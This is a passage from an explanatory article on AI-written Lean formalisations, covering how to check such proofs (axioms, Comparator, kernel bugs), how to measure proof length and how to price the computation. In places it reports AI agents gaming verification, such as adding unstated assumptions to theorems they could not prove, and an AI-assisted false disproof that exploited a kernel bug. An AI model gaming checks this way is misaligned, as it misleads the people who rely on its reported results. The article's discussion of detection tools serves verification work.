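The other rates are less certain. The researchers did no such check on RepoProver or M2F. For all but 30 of the M2F statements, the informal text was M2F's own description of its code, so the 25% mostly measures whether M2F's descriptions match its code. The two automatic tests also disagreed on roughly a quarter of individual statements, although their totals are close. The audit is good evidence that these faults are common, but the exact percentages could easily be wrong.

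Coverage is a separate problem, since OpenMath's agents completed proofs for only 84 of the textbook's 175 statements (48%). Another 12 were stated in Lean but not fully proved, although the paper also lists OpenMath as having no `sorry`.

The audit also measured whether later proofs used earlier results. In both OpenMath and RepoProver, fewer than half of the textbook's dependencies appeared by name in the Lean code. The researchers inspected 30 of the missing dependencies and found that in 24 cases the agent had used a Mathlib lemma instead, which is usually good practice. A missing dependency therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent proved the same thing again.

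An intermediate lemma in the Fermat proof can differ from the source as long as it is true and helps to prove the right final statement, so none of this means that a fifth of the proof is wrong. In a reference work such as the Stacks Project, each statement is part of the product, so the audit matters much more there.

### Does the code compile?

Lean checks the proofs when somebody compiles the code. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat code before publication. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in principle delete his files. His own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

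The code compiled there, though according to Buzzard's September post on Xena it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. The Fermat code has only five to seven times as many lines as Mathlib, so an average line of it takes about three or four times as long to compile. Few mathematicians have a machine like this, so most would have to borrow one to check a proof this large independently.

Code that once compiled may also fail under a newer version of Lean. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's claims. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and only one of the 25 sets of instructions named the version to use. A claim that code compiles should name the Lean version, and the Mathlib version if the code uses Mathlib.

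### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

Code can compile without proving its headline statement. Lean gives a warning for `sorry` but not for a new axiom. An agent stuck on Ribet's theorem could declare it as an axiom, and the proofs that use it would still compile.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including those in imported files. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses at most three:

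- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: related elements become equal when a relation is used to form a quotient.
- `Classical.choice`: a form of the axiom of choice.

If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. Any other name needs an explanation.

The command can't find an assumption in the theorem's own statement. When Axiom's agents added assumptions to theorems they couldn't prove, the list of axioms would have looked normal. People have to find those assumptions by reading the statement.

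Lean code can also run programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could interfere with the process that prints the list. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends checking them with Comparator.

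Comparator is a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. A person writes a challenge file containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name. Comparator checks that the two statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only the three standard axioms.

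Comparator would reject `not_fermat` if the challenge file stated Fermat's Last Theorem correctly, because the assumption in `not_fermat` is different, but it would accept `not_fermat` if the person had made the same mistake in the challenge file. With Comparator, people only have to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses, which is a few lines for Fermat's Last Theorem and thousands for the classification. The Lean code for the Lech paper also has a challenge file, but it states Corollary 5.4, so a successful run would confirm only that corollary.

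Buzzard ran Comparator on the Fermat code, and it passed.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The supposed disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of it (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

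According to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the bug worked even with Comparator. The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of a second, unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Running several checkers therefore gives good protection only if they are up to date.

Lean now includes four additional kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them. One is Breitner's verified checker, con-leche, which can check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the current method does not work for projects as large as the Fermat code. The developers are working on a more compact export format and on ways to check a project in stages. Until these are ready, the largest AI proofs will be the hardest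 to check with a second kernel.

Kernel bugs are probably still a smaller risk than a wrong statement. When Artificial Wasteland ran its 26 files through six kernels, every kernel accepted every file. But thirteen sentences on the site overstated what the files prove.

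## Measuring the length of a proof

Developers usually give the length of a formal proof in lines of code, because lines are easy to count. But the same mathematics can take very different amounts of code. Here are three Lean proofs that if k < m and m < n, then k ≤ n. The first is modelled on an example in Aryal (2026), *Studying proof data with proof theory*.

```lean
-- Two steps, with a named intermediate claim.
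example (k m n : Nat) (h1 : k < m) (h2 : m < n) : k ≤ n := by
  have h3 : k < n := Nat.lt_trans h1 h2
  exact Nat.le_of_lt h3

-- The same two lemmas without the named claim.
example (k m n : Nat) (h1 : k < m) (h2 : m < n) : k ≤ n :=
  Nat.le_of_lt (Nat.lt_trans h1 h2)

-- An automatic tactic does everything.
example (k m n : Nat) (h1 : k < m) (h2 : m < n) : k ≤ n := by omega
```

The `omega` proof has the shortest source text but the longest proof term, which is what the kernel checks, because `omega` adds a full justification of its answer, called a certificate, to the term. The middle proof has the smallest term. The first proof's term is slightly larger because it names the claim `h3`, which it uses only once.

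### What each measure counts

| Measure | What inflates it | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | comments, blank lines, short lines, generated boilerplate | long lines, powerful tactics |
| Lines without boilerplate | comments, blank lines, short lines | a broad definition of boilerplate |
| Source tokens | steps written out by hand | powerful tactics |
| Characters after compression | new names, varied text | repeated text |
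| Declarations | many small lemmas, items that Lean generates itself | a few long proofs |
| Size of the proof term | certificates from tactics | storing repeated parts once |
| Compile time | brute-force calculation, slow hardware | faster tactics, more processor cores |

The length of the Fermat proof differs by about 2.5 million lines between the first two rows. A source token is one name, number or symbol as Lean reads it, and is unrelated to the output tokens that a model provider bills for. A count of source tokens excludes comments and line breaks, and a long name counts the same as a short one.

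The size of a proof term depends heavily on how a program counts repeated parts. Mathlib has a proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈ has determinant 1. Aryal found that its term has 561,653 steps if every repetition counts, but only 8,156 if each distinct part counts once.

Compile time can be almost unrelated to the length of the source. Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, measured proofs in heartbeats, Lean's own unit of computing work. A four-token proof took about 64 million heartbeats because it has the kernel calculate the answer. A 5,538-token proof took about 63 million.

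### The de Bruijn factor

The best-known way to compare a formal proof with its source is the de Bruijn factor. N. G. de Bruijn, who led an early formalisation project called Automath, noticed that translating a book into his system made it longer by a roughly constant "loss factor". He thought the factor might be as large as 10 or 20, but that it did not grow as the book went on. Freek Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, turned this into a measurement:

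> de Bruijn factor = size of the compressed formal text ÷ size of the compressed informal text

The informal text is the TeX source, the code from which mathematicians typeset their papers. Wiedijk compresses both files with gzip because this removes much of the size difference caused by trivial choices. For example, a tab takes one character where spaces might take eight, and the TeX command for "if and only if" takes 15 characters where a proof assistant might use three.

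Wiedijk's first three measurements were:

| Informal text | Proof assistant | Ratio before compression | de Bruijn factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a book on the laws of arithmetic | Automath | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Part of a paper on finite topology | Mizar | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices | Mizar | 6.7 | 4.1 |

The compressed files for Landau's book were 155K and 42K, a ratio of about 3.7. Wiedijk writes that compression generally makes little difference to the ratio, but it made a large difference for the handbook.

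His web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* later listed ten measurements, six of them between 3.1 and 4.1. The others range from 0.44, where the formal text is less than half as long as the original, to 8.8. He attributes the cluster around four to people choosing texts whose difficulty suits their system. If he is right, there is no reason to expect a factor of four when a company picks a theorem because it is famous.

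The few comparable figures for AI proofs are higher. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a solution by the AI system Seed-Prover to the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which ran to 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as the informal solution. That ratio is uncompressed, so it should be compared with Wiedijk's 3.9 to 6.7. It also comes from a single proof of a competition problem.

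### Lines per page

Few projects publish a de Bruijn factor, but most publish a number of lines, and their sources usually have a known number of pages. Dividing one by the other gives a cruder measure:

| Formalisation | Lines | Pages of source | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups (AI) | 43.1 million | 15,000 | about 2,900 |
| Stacks Project (AI) | 16 million | 7,500 | about 2,100 |
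| Four theorems towards the classification (AI, Tsinghua) | 994,000 | 1,037 | about 960 |
| Odd order theorem (human) | over 150,000 | 255 | about 590 |
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook (AI) | 130,000 | 500 | about 260 |

A team led by Georges Gonthier formalised the odd order theorem, also known as the Feit–Thompson theorem, in the proof assistant Coq. The figures for it come from *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025). Bernstein points out that 150,000 lines would fill 3,000 printed pages at 50 lines to a page. That is about 12 times the length of the original paper. On the same assumption, the classification code is about 57 times as long as its source, the Stacks code 43 times and the textbook code 5 times.

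Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) chose the textbook for *Automatic Textbook Formalization* because it gives complete proofs and Mathlib already had the background it needed. Research papers leave out much more, so a formal version has more to add for each page. Axiom's classification code is therefore not necessarily eleven times as wasteful as the textbook code.

That explanation works less well for the Stacks Project, whose editors also require complete proofs. Its pages may contain more mathematics than a textbook's, and the code may be more repetitive. Mathlib also had less of the necessary background. The line count doesn't show how much each of these factors contributes.

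The number of pages can be uncertain too. According to Scientific American (2015), some people put the proof of the classification closer to 10,000 pages than 15,000, and a count of 10,000 would raise the ratio to about 4,300 lines per page. The agents also may not have translated exactly those pages. Cureton and colleagues list 139 source works in the plan the agents started from, but 715 papers and books for the finished project.

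The table's closest comparison between people and AI is for the odd order theorem, which both a human project and the Tsinghua project proved. The Tsinghua code has about 1.6 times as many lines per page. But it also covers three other theorems, follows a different set of sources and may use a different proof assistant, so this is weak evidence that AI proofs are longer.

#### Why 129 pages is the wrong number for Fermat

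The 1995 version of Wiles's proof is 129 pages long. Dividing 13.4 million lines by 129 gives about 104,000 lines per page, about 36 times the figure for the classification. Using the 154-page exposition that the agents followed gives about 87,000 lines per page, still about 30 times the classification's figure.

Both ratios are wrong because the lines and the pages cover different mathematics. Wiles could cite Mazur's theorem, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and the theory of modular curves in a few words each, but the agents had to formalise whatever they needed from this work. The literature behind it runs to thousands of pages. The ratio should use all the pages whose content was formalised, but I found no such count.

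If the Fermat code had as many lines per page as Axiom's two projects, its 13.4 million lines would correspond to between 4,700 and 6,300 pages. Nothing shows that the rate is the same, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate of what the agents read. It still gives a more sensible idea of the scale than 129 pages does.

In a 2020 Zulip discussion, *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, Buzzard gave similar reasons for doubting that Lean has a single de Bruijn factor. A formalisation may include a lot of supporting code that no textbook mentions, and may draw on several printed sources. He added that the factor might differ between branches of mathematics.

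### Lines per declaration

Counting declarations avoids the problem of counting pages, but only if every project counts the same kind of item. The classification has 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations, or about 21 lines per declaration, and the combinatorics textbook has about 22. The Fermat run has 13.4 million lines and 30,300 theorems, or about 442 lines per theorem. Comparing lines per theorem with lines per declaration makes the Fermat proofs look twenty times as long.

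But the count of 30,300 leaves out the smaller lemmas inside the agents' files. Including them raises the total to about 562,500, with an average of 24 lines each. Adding the definitions would lower that average a little further, so there is no sign that a typical Fermat declaration is unusually long.

The same thing happens in reverse with the textbook. Gloeckle and colleagues chose 340 main theorems and definitions as targets. Dividing the line count by those instead of by all 5,900 declarations gives 382 lines per target, close to the misleading figure for Fermat.

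Human projects have this problem too. In *Another factor*, a message to the mailing list of the Mizar proof assistant, Wiedijk compared the number of numbered items in a book with the number of theorems and definitions in its formal version. The formal version had about 8 times as many, or 13 times as many counting the supporting articles.

Mathlib has about 418,000 theorems and definitions in a little over two million lines, or about five lines each. Human reviewers push contributors to keep proofs short, which probably explains part of the gap with the AI projects. But Lean also generates some declarations automatically, and including them in the count makes the average look shorter.

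### Why machine-written proofs run long

Part of the length is necessary, because an agent that needs a theorem missing from Mathlib has to prove it, as a person would. The rest comes from how models learn and work, and from how little tidying up people ask them to do.

Gu and colleagues attribute the length of AI proofs to how the models are trained. Developers often train a proving model by rewarding it when Lean accepts a proof. A proof of 50 lines earns the same reward as one of 5,000, so training doesn't favour the shorter one. The resulting proofs contain redundant steps and heavy automation where a single lemma would do. Similarly, an agent's task in a large formalisation run is finished once the proof compiles, whatever its length.

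To look for waste inside the proofs, Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's October release and compared their proof terms with those of Mathlib and two human research projects. Among other things, he tested whether intermediate claims, such as `h3` above, make a proof shorter. A claim saves space only if the proof uses it more than once. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's and 26% of those in the human research projects.

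He also looked for missed opportunities. If a proof needs the same inequality three times, the author can prove it once and refer back to it. Aryal calculated how much repetition of this kind each proof could avoid, and how much its author did avoid:

| Proofs | Share of possible saving achieved | Same, for proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
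| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing (Gauss) | 14% | 33% |

The last column matters because tactics such as `omega` generate repetitive certificates that no author can tidy up. Leaving out proofs that use these tactics narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

These faults make OpenAI's proofs less economical than human research code, but they don't make the proof terms much longer. The typical theorem in OpenAI's projects took 27 steps, against 18.5 in Mathlib and 29 in the human research projects. Aryal attributes most of the difference from Mathlib to automation, which 21% of OpenAI's proofs use, compared with 4% of Mathlib's. The human sample is small, though, with 11 compiled projects from two research efforts.

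Agents also repeat work between proofs, when they prove a lemma that another agent has already proved. They also develop theory that nobody needs, which Gloeckle and colleagues call "rabbit hole" content. Their code base kept growing until they changed the agents' instructions, which led to a clean-up.

It is less clear that AI projects make poorer use of the lemmas they do have. In an early sample of 67 OpenAI projects, Aryal found that lemmas shortened the code more than in Mathlib, but the difference was no longer significant in a sample of 94 projects. His test would not detect two slightly different versions of the same lemma.

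#### How one proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408

In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) describes a clear case of waste in his topology project. By the Tietze extension theorem, a continuous function on a closed part of a well-behaved space extends continuously to the whole space. The textbook builds the extension as an infinite sum in which each term corrects the error left by the terms before it.

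Finishing the proof required showing that the sum converges to a continuous function. The textbook covers the necessary theory eight sections later, and the agent was under instructions to follow the order of the book. The agent wrote out one correction term after another instead of proving the missing theorem. Eleven useless rounds lengthened the proof from 865 lines to 5,408 in almost four hours.

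The agent eventually worked out that it needed the later theory, formalised it and finished the proof, which is 10,369 lines long. The useless rounds also added lines, so the proof's sixfold growth that afternoon was not a reliable sign of progress.

### How far AI can shorten the proofs

If a program can remove most of a proof and Lean still accepts the rest, the original was longer than it needed to be. Gu and colleagues trained a fairly small language model, ProofOptimizer, to shorten proofs. It proposes many shorter versions of a proof, Lean checks them, and the model starts again from the shortest one that passes.

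They tested it on proofs that AI systems had written for three sets of competition problems:

| Problems | Proofs | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competitions | 194 | 87% |
| PutnamBench, from a US undergraduate competition | 75 | 57% |
| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 4 | 49% |

On PutnamBench the average length fell by only 45%, from 1,468 tokens to 811, because the longest proofs shrank least. The shortened Olympiad proofs were still between 4,000 and 20,500 tokens long.

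Newer models do much better. In November 2026 Rao and colleagues described their entry in a competition for rewriting Lean proofs, which limited spending on the model to $3 per proof. They used a general-purpose OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, and kept a rewritten proof only if it improved a combined score for length, compile time and compatibility with other versions of Lean. Across 60 proofs, the total length fell by 87%, from 85,453 tokens to 11,356. The average cost was $2.83 per proof, excluding the computers that ran Lean.

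The most dramatic cut was to a 294-line proof of a 1964 Putnam problem about families of overlapping sets. The model replaced 1,754 tokens with 27 by using an existing Mathlib theorem that describes the largest such families. The original was long because its author had missed this theorem.

Rao and colleagues don't report which of the 60 original proofs a machine wrote, so their 87% figure doesn't measure how wasteful AI proofs are. Ten of the proofs came from CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, and those shrank by 71% on average. Human authors also write longer proofs than necessary, particularly when nobody has asked for the shortest possible proof.

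It also isn't safe to apply these percentages to the Fermat or classification code. That code might shrink by more, because both systems rewrite one proof at a time without changing its statement, so they can't merge duplicate lemmas or remove theory the project never needed. It might also shrink by less, because a typical lemma in a large project may already be short. One of the 60 proofs had only four tokens, and the model found no shorter one.

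Shortening a whole project could also be expensive. At $2.83 each, the 562,500 theorems and lemmas in the Fermat code would cost about $1.6 million to shorten. The true figure could be much lower, since most of them are probably far shorter than the competition proofs, but the potential cost helps explain why a developer might publish the long version.

Shorter proofs are usually faster to check. In Gu and colleagues' PutnamBench test, 50 of the 75 shortened proofs ran more than 10% faster, but a few became much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brief command to try every case. When the system minimised heartbeats instead of length, it no longer produced these slow proofs, and its results were only slightly longer.

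### What length can support

A line count gives a rough idea of the size of a job. The classification code has more than 300 times as many lines as the combinatorics textbook, a difference that padding couldn't plausibly explain. The count also gives some indication of how much memory and time a reader will need to compile the code.

Length is a poor guide to difficulty. Shortening the proof of the 1964 Putnam problem to 27 tokens did not make the problem any easier. Bernstein, who wrote formal proofs for four of his own papers, calls line counts "terribly misleading" about effort. One of his proofs has 2,150 lines and another has 9,951, but the proofs for each paper took him only a few weeks.

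Judging a proof's quality also requires evidence other than its length. A short proof can be unreadable if its author has golfed it, that is, cut every possible character at the expense of clarity. For this reason, *Proof-Refactor* (2026), which describes a system for reorganising AI-written proofs, treats length as only a secondary measure. Counting lemmas is just as unreliable, because a system can split a proof into many pieces that nobody would reuse.

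## Pricing the computation

The Next Web's figure of $300,000 for the Fermat proof comes from a single multiplication, output tokens times their public price. Output is only one item on the bill. A fuller account would be:

> cost = output tokens × output price + fresh input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cache price + compiling and checking + failed runs + a share of the scaffold

Input tokens are everything the model reads before it writes, including its instructions, Lean files, compiler errors and its own earlier messages. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and stored so that the model can reread it at a lower price. Storing text this way costs more than ordinary input, so caching saves money only if the model rereads the text.

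Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective from 31 August, confirms the $50 price that The Next Web used for Claude Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.2 prices below come from Anthropic's more recent *Pricing*.

| Price per million tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $50 | $50 | $40 | $25 |
| Fresh input | $10 | $10 | $8 | $5 |
| Storing input for one hour | $20 | $20 | $16 | $10 |
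| Reading stored input | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.50 |

### Why agents read far more than they write

An agent's scaffold normally sends the model the whole conversation so far at every turn. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and Lean code, and each turn adds 400 tokens from the model and 600 from the compiler. After 50 turns, the model has written 20,000 tokens and read 1,725,000, about 86 times as many.

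At Fable 5.1's prices, the agent's output costs $1.00. Its input costs $17.25 without a cache, or about $1.15 with a cache that keeps text for five minutes and costs $12.50 per million tokens to fill. Caching therefore saves about $16, which is more than the total cost of the output.

Real runs can have an even higher ratio of input to output tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues report that the agents in the algebraic combinatorics project read about 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million. That is 148 input tokens for each output token. An average agent took 55 turns, so the model read a typical piece of text about 28 times.

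### The Fermat run at list price

The Fermat agents produced about six billion output tokens. At $50 per million, that comes to $300,000, which can be divided in several ways:

| Unit | Number | Output cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem used in the final proof | 29,511 | about $10 |
| Theorem or lemma, including those local to a file | 562,500 | about 53 cents |
| Line of Lean | 13.4 million | about 2.2 cents |
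| Line without boilerplate | 10.5 million | about 2.9 cents |

The run used about 450 output tokens per final line, which accounts for the cost of 2.2 cents per line. This is the least useful of these figures, because writing the same proof in twice as many lines for the same money would halve the cost per line with no benefit. The cost per theorem has a similar weakness, since agents can split one theorem into ten.

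### What the $300,000 leaves out

#### Input tokens

Anthropic does not report the number of input tokens for the Fermat run, so any figure is an assumption. The table below shows how much this assumption matters. The first four rows use an assumed ratio of 50 input tokens per output token, and the last uses the textbook run's ratio of 148. Where the table shows 3.6% of the input being written to the cache, this is the share that would be new if the model read each piece of text 28 times.

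| Assumption | Input tokens | Input cost | Total with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1, all read from the cache at $0.25 | 300 billion | $75,000 | $375,000 |
| 50 to 1, all read from the cache at $1.00 | 300 billion | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 50 to 1, 3.6% stored at $20, the rest read at $0.25 | 300 billion | $287,000 | $587,000 |
| 50 to 1, no cache | 300 billion | $3 million | $3.3 million |
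| 148 to 1, 3.6% stored at $20, the rest read at $0.25 | 889 billion | $852,000 | $1.15 million |

The first row is the most favourable case, but it is not quite possible because the provider has to process text once before caching it. The no-cache row is unlikely because a company running agents for 11 days would almost certainly use a cache. A total between about $400,000 and $1.2 million seems plausible at Fable 5.1's prices, but a different ratio of input to output could put it outside that range.

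The second row uses the cache price of Fable 5, the version on sale during the run. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two weeks after the agents finished. The base prices stayed the same, but the price of reading from the cache fell by three-quarters.

#### Failed attempts

Anthropic does not say whether the six billion tokens include the earlier, failed attempts, though they appear to cover only the successful run.

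About 7% of the non-boilerplate code survives from the failed attempts. If each of those lines took as many tokens as a line from the successful run, the failed attempts would add about 450 million output tokens, or $23,000. This estimate excludes tokens spent on discarded code. If the failed attempts together used as many tokens as the successful run, the total cost would double.

#### Compiling and checking

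Lean runs on ordinary computers, not on the language model, so its cost never appears in a token count. Renting time for the agents themselves is cheap. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host a running agent session, so 50 agents working for 11 days would add about $1,060. (The 50 is an assumption, since Anthropic only says "dozens".)

Large Lean projects need much bigger machines than a hosted session is likely to provide. The textbook agents used eight machines for compiling, and Buzzard needed 96 processor cores to compile the Fermat code. In the Fermat run, the platform checked every proof as it came in, then Anthropic fetched the whole tree and recompiled it on separate machines. Anthropic doesn't say how much this checking and compiling cost. The amount would have to be very large to rival the cost of the tokens, but somebody repeating the work on a small budget would notice it.

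Better software can reduce the cost of checking. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeanProbe, a tool that keeps the earlier part of a Lean file in memory, checks each new attempt roughly 9 to 14 times faster than a method that rechecks the file from the start.

#### The scaffold

People had to design and test Prove2Me before the agents could use it. Someone who already has the platform and wants to formalise another theorem can ignore the cost of that work. But an estimate of what it cost to develop the ability to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem would include all of it, along with the cost of the experiments that didn't work. No public figure exists for the platform or the failed experiments.

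### Whose cost is it?

Four different amounts can go by the name of "the cost" of an AI run.

The list-price cost is the number of tokens times the public price per token. It is easy to check and allows a rough comparison between runs, even if nobody paid that amount. The $300,000 figure is the list-price cost of the output tokens only.

The developer's cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and staff. The Next Web says that running its own model costs a company less than the list price, which is probably true because the list price normally has to cover other expenses and leave a profit. But chips can't serve paying customers during the 11 days they work on a proof, and an economist would count the lost income as a cost too.

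A subscriber's cost is the monthly fee, however much computation the subscriber uses within the plan's limits.

The cost of repeating the result is what an outsider would expect to spend, including on failed attempts, to get another proof of the same theorem. If one attempt in three succeeds and every attempt costs the same, the expected cost is three times that of a single attempt. Anthropic has reported several failures and one success on Fermat's Last Theorem, but the scaffold changed in between, so these attempts don't give a success rate for the current system.

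#### Using a public model's price for an unreleased one

The agents used an internal model that Anthropic calls "roughly comparable" to Fable 5.1, which presumably means the two have similar abilities. Their running costs may still differ, because a research model may be larger, or its developers may not yet have made it efficient.

A list price is also a commercial decision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents Fable 5.2 as more capable than Fable 5.1, yet it costs 20% less per token. Six billion output tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost $240,000, and its faster mode would double that to $480,000. Requiring the computation to run in the United States would add 10% to the price of either model. Anthropic's half-price batch service suits this work poorly because it processes requests in bulk with a delay, and an agent needs each answer before it can take the next step.

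The number of tokens would also depend on the model. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested two models in the same system, AutoformBot, in which many agents formalise a textbook together. They used Richard Stanley's textbook on algebraic combinatorics, with 39 target statements. After 1.2 billion tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 92% of the targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 46%. An outsider who tried to repeat the Fermat proof with a cheaper model could therefore pay more, or never finish.

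### The textbook's $100,000

The algebraic combinatorics project has one of the most detailed public cost estimates. Gloeckle and colleagues recorded the tokens each type of agent used, but not how much of the input came from the cache. Without caching, the run would have cost $430,000 at list price. They estimated the effect of caching by treating all the agents' conversations as identical.

If a conversation has T turns and each turn adds m tokens, the model reads m tokens on the first turn, 2m on the second, and so on. The total is mT(T + 1)/2, although the conversation contains only mT different tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues knew the total and the average number of turns, so they could work out the rest. With the prices of Claude Opus 4.5, the model they used, the calculation goes as follows:

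| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 561 million | $25 | $14,000 |
| Reading from the cache | 83.2 billion | $0.50 | $41,600 |
| Reading each token for the first time and storing it | 2.98 billion | $15 | $44,700 |
| Total | | | about $100,000 |

The $15 in the third row adds the ordinary input price of $5 to the storage price of $10. Under Anthropic's current rules, the storage price replaces the input price, so the formula seems to count the first reading twice. Correcting this lowers the total to about $85,000. The formula may also undercount, because it assumes that stored text was always still there when an agent needed it. Agents sometimes waited a long time to merge their work, and any text that expired in the meantime would have had to be stored again.

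Output makes up 14% of this estimate. Pricing the textbook the way The Next Web priced the Fermat proof would give $14,000, about a seventh of the team's figure.

The $100,000 works out to about $200 per page of the book, $300 per target theorem or definition, and 77 cents per line of code. The agents wrote about 4,300 output tokens for each line of the final code, nearly ten times as many as in the Fermat run. The Fermat run's better models and scaffold may explain part of the difference, and so may its generated boilerplate, which takes few tokens per line.

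#### How much of it was waste

About 53% of the input tokens with a recorded outcome went to agents that never finished, mostly because of technical faults early in the run. Another 20% went to agents whose changes reached the final code. The rest probably includes tokens used by reviewers, which weren't wasted even though reviewers don't submit changes.

Gloeckle and colleagues expect that fixing these faults, and stopping agents from proving results they weren't asked for, could make the same job 3 to 10 times cheaper with the same model, at between $10,000 and $33,000. They had fixed several of the faults by the end of the run, so some improvement is likely, but they did not formalise the book again to measure it.

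#### The comparison with salaries

According to the paper's abstract, the cost matches or undercuts the salaries of a team of human experts. The section on costs makes the more cautious claim that the price "approaches, and may even undercut" that of a human team. Neither passage gives a salary, a team size or a number of months, so readers cannot check the comparison.

Assuming an expert costs $100,000 a year, which is low for some countries, the AI run breaks even if people would need one person-year to formalise the same 500 pages. That is about two pages of graduate mathematics every working day. Most formalisation projects have been slower, so the claim is believable, but it also assumes that the AI and the people would produce equally good code.

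#### Other books cost very different amounts

Some of the same researchers later ran AutoformBot on 26 open-access textbooks. The runs used 183 billion tokens and produced about 484,000 lines of Lean, excluding comments and blank lines. Rammal and colleagues estimate that this was already cheaper per line than expert human work, though of lower quality. They give no dollar figure. Measuring cost per line also makes longer code look cheaper.

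If an average token cost as much as in the earlier textbook run, the 26 books would have cost about $220,000. The same assumption gives these figures for individual books:

| Book | Statements formalised | Tokens | Illustrative cost | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 0.6 billion | $700 | $4 |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 | 15.4 billion | $18,000 | $40 |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 45.4 billion | $54,000 | $730 |
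| All 26 books | 2,855 of 4,007 | 183.2 billion | $219,000 | $77 |

The dollar amounts depend on the assumed price, but the ratios depend only on the token counts. A statement in the Lie groups book took about 180 times as many tokens as one in the real analysis book. Mathlib already covers much of real analysis, so the agents had far less to build there.

The cost per statement also leaves out the hardest material. Rammal and colleagues stopped working on a book when each new success required exponentially more computation, and the agents finished 71% of the statements overall. Finishing the other 29% could cost more than the first 71% did. The Fermat agents could not stop early in this way, because a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is incomplete if any lemma is missing.

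### What a subscription hides

According to Urban, the language-model subscriptions for the two weeks of the topology project cost about $100. That is less than a tenth of a cent per line, and a thousandth of the estimated cost of the combinatorics textbook, which has about the same number of lines.

Part of the price gap probably reflects a real difference in computation. Urban used a single agent working in order, which didn't have to wait for others to merge their work, and didn't launch thousands of agents that later crashed. Urban also used a different proof assistant and an easier book. But a subscription fee doesn't measure computation, so we can't tell from the two prices how much of the gap is due to these differences.

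By a rough calculation, $100 would not cover the tokens for Urban's agent at list prices. The agent ran on either ChatGPT (mostly version 5.2) or Claude Sonnet 4.5. At Sonnet's list price of $15 per million output tokens, $100 buys 6.7 million tokens, or about 50 per line, with nothing left for input. An agent that tries several versions of a proof and rereads its files uses much more. At the Fermat run's rate of 450 output tokens per line, the output alone would have cost about $880.

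A subscriber pays a fixed fee to use the model up to a limit. Light users help pay for heavy users, and the provider may accept a loss on the heaviest. Urban's $100 is still the correct figure for what one person had to pay, and that may be the only figure that matters to a mathematician with a small budget.

The price of a subscription is a poor guide to what a much larger project would cost. Usage limits mean that a subscriber who needs a hundred times the computation must wait longer, buy more subscriptions or pay by the token. A provider can also tighten the limits, which would change the cost of the next project even if the model stayed the same. When Anthropic's researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem on three personal subscriptions, the company published neither the number of tokens they used nor the share of the plans' limits they used. Without at least one of these figures, nobody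 can work out what the project would have cost at list prices.

### How the scaffold changes the bill

The same model can use very different amounts of computation to formalise the same paper. Milikić and colleagues tested this with LeanFlow, a system that turns a mathematical paper into a Lean project. It first drafts the definitions and statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and a fresh instance of the model compares them with the paper. A program then gives the model one theorem at a time, records failed attempts, and moves on only when Lean accepts the proof.

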